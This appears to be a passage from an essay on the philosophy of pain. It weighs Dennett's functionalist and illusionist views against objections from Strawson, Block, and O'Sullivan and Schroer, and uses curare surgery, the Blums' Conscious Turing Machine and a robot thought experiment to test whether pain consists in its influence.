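Dennett's comparison of consciousness with fame doesn't prove that nothing is left over to explain. A man can't be widely known without being famous, because "famous" means widely known, but "hurts" doesn't obviously mean "makes someone want it to stop". Dennett needs his arguments against qualia to show that the two cases are alike, and those arguments are stronger against the claim that we know our own experiences perfectly than against the claim that experiences have a felt quality.

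### Functionalism and illusionism

A functionalist thinks that feeling is real and consists in what a brain state does. An *illusionist* thinks that the private, intrinsic quality many philosophers call feeling only seems to exist. Someone can hold both views by saying that burns really hurt, that the hurting consists in what the brain state does, and that people are mistaken when they take it for something more.

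Dennett held both views. In 2016 he published an article calling illusionism the obvious default theory of consciousness. Two years later, the philosopher Galen Strawson wrote that if Dennett was right, nobody had ever really suffered. Dennett replied in *The New York Review of Books* that of course consciousness exists, but it "just isn't what most people think it is". In his view, the illusion is the belief that people are directly acquainted with qualia. He compared this to a magic trick. Someone who watches a magician saw a woman in half should rule out ordinary explanations before deciding the magic is real.

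Dennett also differs from many functionalists, who hope to define pain by a fixed role that is the same in everyone who has it. He thinks every mental event is a physical event with a function, but doubts that any single description of a function fits every pain. In his introduction to *Brainstorms*, he says there is no more reason to expect two people to share the same "program" than to expect their brains to be chemically identical.

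Strawson answered that an illusion of this kind is impossible, because anyone who seems to have qualia does have them. If it seems to someone that they are in agony, they are in agony. He quotes Dennett's 2007 reply that there are no real seemings, only judgements. For Dennett, these judgements are about qualia in the way that John Updike's novels are about Rabbit Angstrom, who doesn't exist. Baßler's *Qualia Explained Away* develops this part of Dennett's theory with an imaginary history in which simple creatures evolve to believe in qualia.

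If "seeming" means a felt appearance, Strawson is right, but Dennett thinks it means only a judgement. Dennett's position is harder to accept for pain than for colour, because a person with a burnt hand doesn't just judge that something terrible is happening. Dennett could agree and say that the judgement comes with distress, distraction and an urgent wish for relief, all of which are real. Strawson would then ask whether the distress is felt, and Dennett would answer by describing its effects.

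### Pain without influence and influence without pain

If being in pain consists in having a certain influence, neither should occur without the other. Surgery under curare is a possible case of pain without the influence. Curare paralyses the muscles but doesn't dull pain. In the 1940s some doctors mistook it for an anaesthetic and used it in major surgery. The patients lay still and afterwards complained that they had felt every cut. According to the 1978 paper, most of the patients were infants and small children, and the doctors didn't believe them until another doctor tried the drug himself.

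These patients' pain did not affect their movements, but it greatly affected their thoughts. They wanted the operation to stop and tried to say so. The influence account is about what happens in the brain, so these cases are consistent with it.

Dennett makes the case harder by adding a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. He says most people would still refuse to have this combination instead of a real anaesthetic. His account allows for their refusal, because the pain would dominate the patient's mind throughout the operation.

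But suppose the drug erased every moment as soon as it had passed, so that a cut could cause a flash of agony with no consequences. In the 2001 paper, Dennett says that the idea of a content being conscious for a few milliseconds without any of the normal consequences is as incoherent as that of someone being famous for a few minutes without any. A functionalist could add that a real flash of agony would have to interrupt something or make the patient want it to stop, if only for an instant. If it did neither, nobody, including the patient a moment later, could ever have evidence that it happened.

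This is the functionalist's best answer, but it assumes that a pain nobody could ever detect is impossible. Block uses the example of the unnoticed drill to argue that experience can occur without access. According to Reducing Suffering's *consciousness is a process not a moment*, Michael Cohen and Dennett replied that science can't study an experience to which the person has no access. That is a good reason not to base a science on such experiences, but it doesn't show that they never occur.

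Influence without pain is easier to find. A dental patient with a numb jaw may think about nothing but the drill. Soldiers with serious battle wounds often show no discomfort while they wait for treatment, then complain bitterly about a clumsy blood test. Their wounds surely have a large influence on what they think and do.

A functionalist can reply that only some kinds of influence are pain. The dental patient is afraid, but the tooth isn't sending a signal they want to end. The soldiers know they are wounded, but their brains haven't interpreted the signals from the wounds in the way that normally produces distress. This is a reasonable answer, but the functionalist then has to say which kinds of influence count as pain. Dennett's view that pain has no essential features makes this hard for him. He can leave the question to brain science, but until scientists answer it, "pain is influence"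 is only an outline of a theory.

### Whether pain has its effects because it hurts

O'Sullivan and Schroer (2012) argue in *Painful Reasons* that functionalists get the order of explanation backwards. When someone stamps on a man's toe, he wants the pain to stop because it is unpleasant. But for a functionalist, the pain is unpleasant partly because it makes him want it to stop.

They add that functionalism makes an informative explanation empty. If pain is by definition a state that makes people want it to stop, then saying that the man wanted it to stop because it hurt explains nothing.

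Functionalists can answer the second point with the example of a sleeping pill. A sleeping pill is by definition something that makes people sleep, but saying that a woman fell asleep because she took one is still informative. It rules out other causes, such as a boring lecture, and implies that something in the pill was responsible. In the same way, saying that the man wanted relief because it hurt means that a certain kind of brain state made him want it. Scientists can then find out what that state is and how it works.

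The answer to the first point is that unpleasantness consists of many effects, some of which can explain others. A novelist's fame can explain why a television host invited him, even though such invitations are part of being famous, because he was already well known in other ways. Similarly, a pain that has already broken the man's concentration and made him tense can strengthen his wish for it to stop.

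O'Sullivan and Schroer expect something like this reply. They say we also need the unpleasantness to explain the other effects, such as jumping up and down and shouting "ouch". A functionalist has to concede that something must cause the first effect, but can say that the cause is a brain state, which counts as unpleasant because of what states of that kind normally do. This explains the man's behaviour coherently, but it conflicts with the common belief that the hurting comes first and produces everything else.

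The philosopher Austen Clark (2005), in *Painfulness is not a quale*, defends a view open to the same objection. He thinks the painfulness of a pain is motivational, which means it lies in the connection between the sensation and the person's desires and isn't another quality alongside the burning or throbbing. His evidence includes people on opiates, who seem to keep the sensation without minding it.

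O'Sullivan and Schroer find the same problem in Murat Aydede's entry on pain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Aydede criticised the idea that painfulness consists in a desire for the experience to stop, since people have the desire *because* the experience is painful. Later in the entry, he suggests that a functional role explains painfulness. O'Sullivan and Schroer think his own criticism rules this out, because that role includes the same desire. Clark could reply that painfulness is a tendency to produce desires and not any particular desire. A glass breaks because it is fragile, although being fragile is just a tendency to break. Painfulness could explain the desire in the same way, but most people would expect the hurt of a stamped toe to be more than a tendency.

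Even if O'Sullivan and Schroer are right, it doesn't follow that pain has a private quality beyond what the brain does. They also reject qualia theories, because a bare quality with no meaning wouldn't give anyone a reason to look after a hurt toe. They argue that how a pain feels depends on what it represents about the body, and they want to explain this representation without assuming any feeling. They disagree with Dennett about what explains the hurt, but agree that it has an explanation.

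### A machine with an injury signal

The computer scientists Blum and Blum (2024) make the disagreement more concrete in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* by describing a *Conscious Turing Machine*, a simplified mathematical version of the global workspace. It has 2<sup>24</sup> (about 17 million) processors, none of them in charge, and a stage that holds one piece of information at a time. The processors compete to put their information on the stage, with chance partly deciding the winner, and the stage broadcasts the winning piece to all of them.

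The broadcast is the machine's version of access. To account for feeling, the Blums add a model of the machine and its surroundings, made of labelled sketches, and an internal language, "Brainish", which combines sights, sounds, smells and other kinds of information and provides the labels. The model and the language develop together. The Blums think the machine has subjective experiences when the stage broadcasts these labelled sketches and the processors unpack them. They believe that the model and Brainish have important roles in producing feelings such as pain and pleasure.

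An injury signal in a machine of this type could have a large negative weight. Suppose a signal's chance of reaching the stage is proportional to the size of its weight, whether positive or negative. A damaged arm produces a signal of −900, and ten other processors each submit a signal of 10. The sizes add up to 1,000, so the injury signal reaches the stage 90% of the time. Suppose also that any broadcast below −500 makes every processor stop its work and look for a way to reduce the signal.

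Dennett would ask what happens next. He cites with approval the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's point that strong activity in a brain area isn't a sign of consciousness until we know how the brain uses it. If the processors received "−900" and carried on as before, a functionalist would say that the machine wasn't in pain. Even with the rule about dropping work, a functionalist might find a lot missing. The signal may not change the machine's long-term goals, and the machine may not remember it, dread it, or become worse at other tasks because of it. An engineer could add each of these effects, and once the machine had enough of them, the functionalist would have no reason left to deny that it was in pain.

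A critic would say that the feeling was missing from the start and none of these additions would supply it. A sketch of an arm with the label "pain" looks a lot like the robot's light with the label "dull throb". In *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, the computer scientist Bishop (2009) develops a more specific objection from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If we are free to interpret physical states however we like, the changing states of almost any object, even a rock, can count as the steps of a program. So if running the right program were enough for pain, pain would be nearly everywhere.

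Bishop's argument works best against the idea that pain depends only on a program in the abstract. A rock's states may match the steps of a program on paper, but no part of the rock would have behaved differently if the injury had been worse. Blum and Blum similarly say that the machine's feeling of consciousness depends on "what's under the hood" rather than on its pattern of inputs and outputs, and that a simulation which changed its main internal structures wouldn't generally have the same experiences.

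Some functionalists would disagree with them about this. Strawson quotes a 1993 paper in which Dennett agreed that two organisms that behave exactly alike must also be psychologically alike. If so, a machine that behaved just like the Blums' machine would feel whatever theirs felt, however it worked inside. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) avoids this disagreement with the example of Harry, a robot who passes for an ordinary American. His inner flow of information also matches a person's, although his hardware is different. Nearly all functionalists would say that Harry is in pain when he burns his hand.

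A critic can know everything about the inner workings of a robot, Harry, and still doubt that the burn hurts him. But if those workings match a person's, Harry has the same doubts about other robots and is as certain as a person would be that his own hand hurts.
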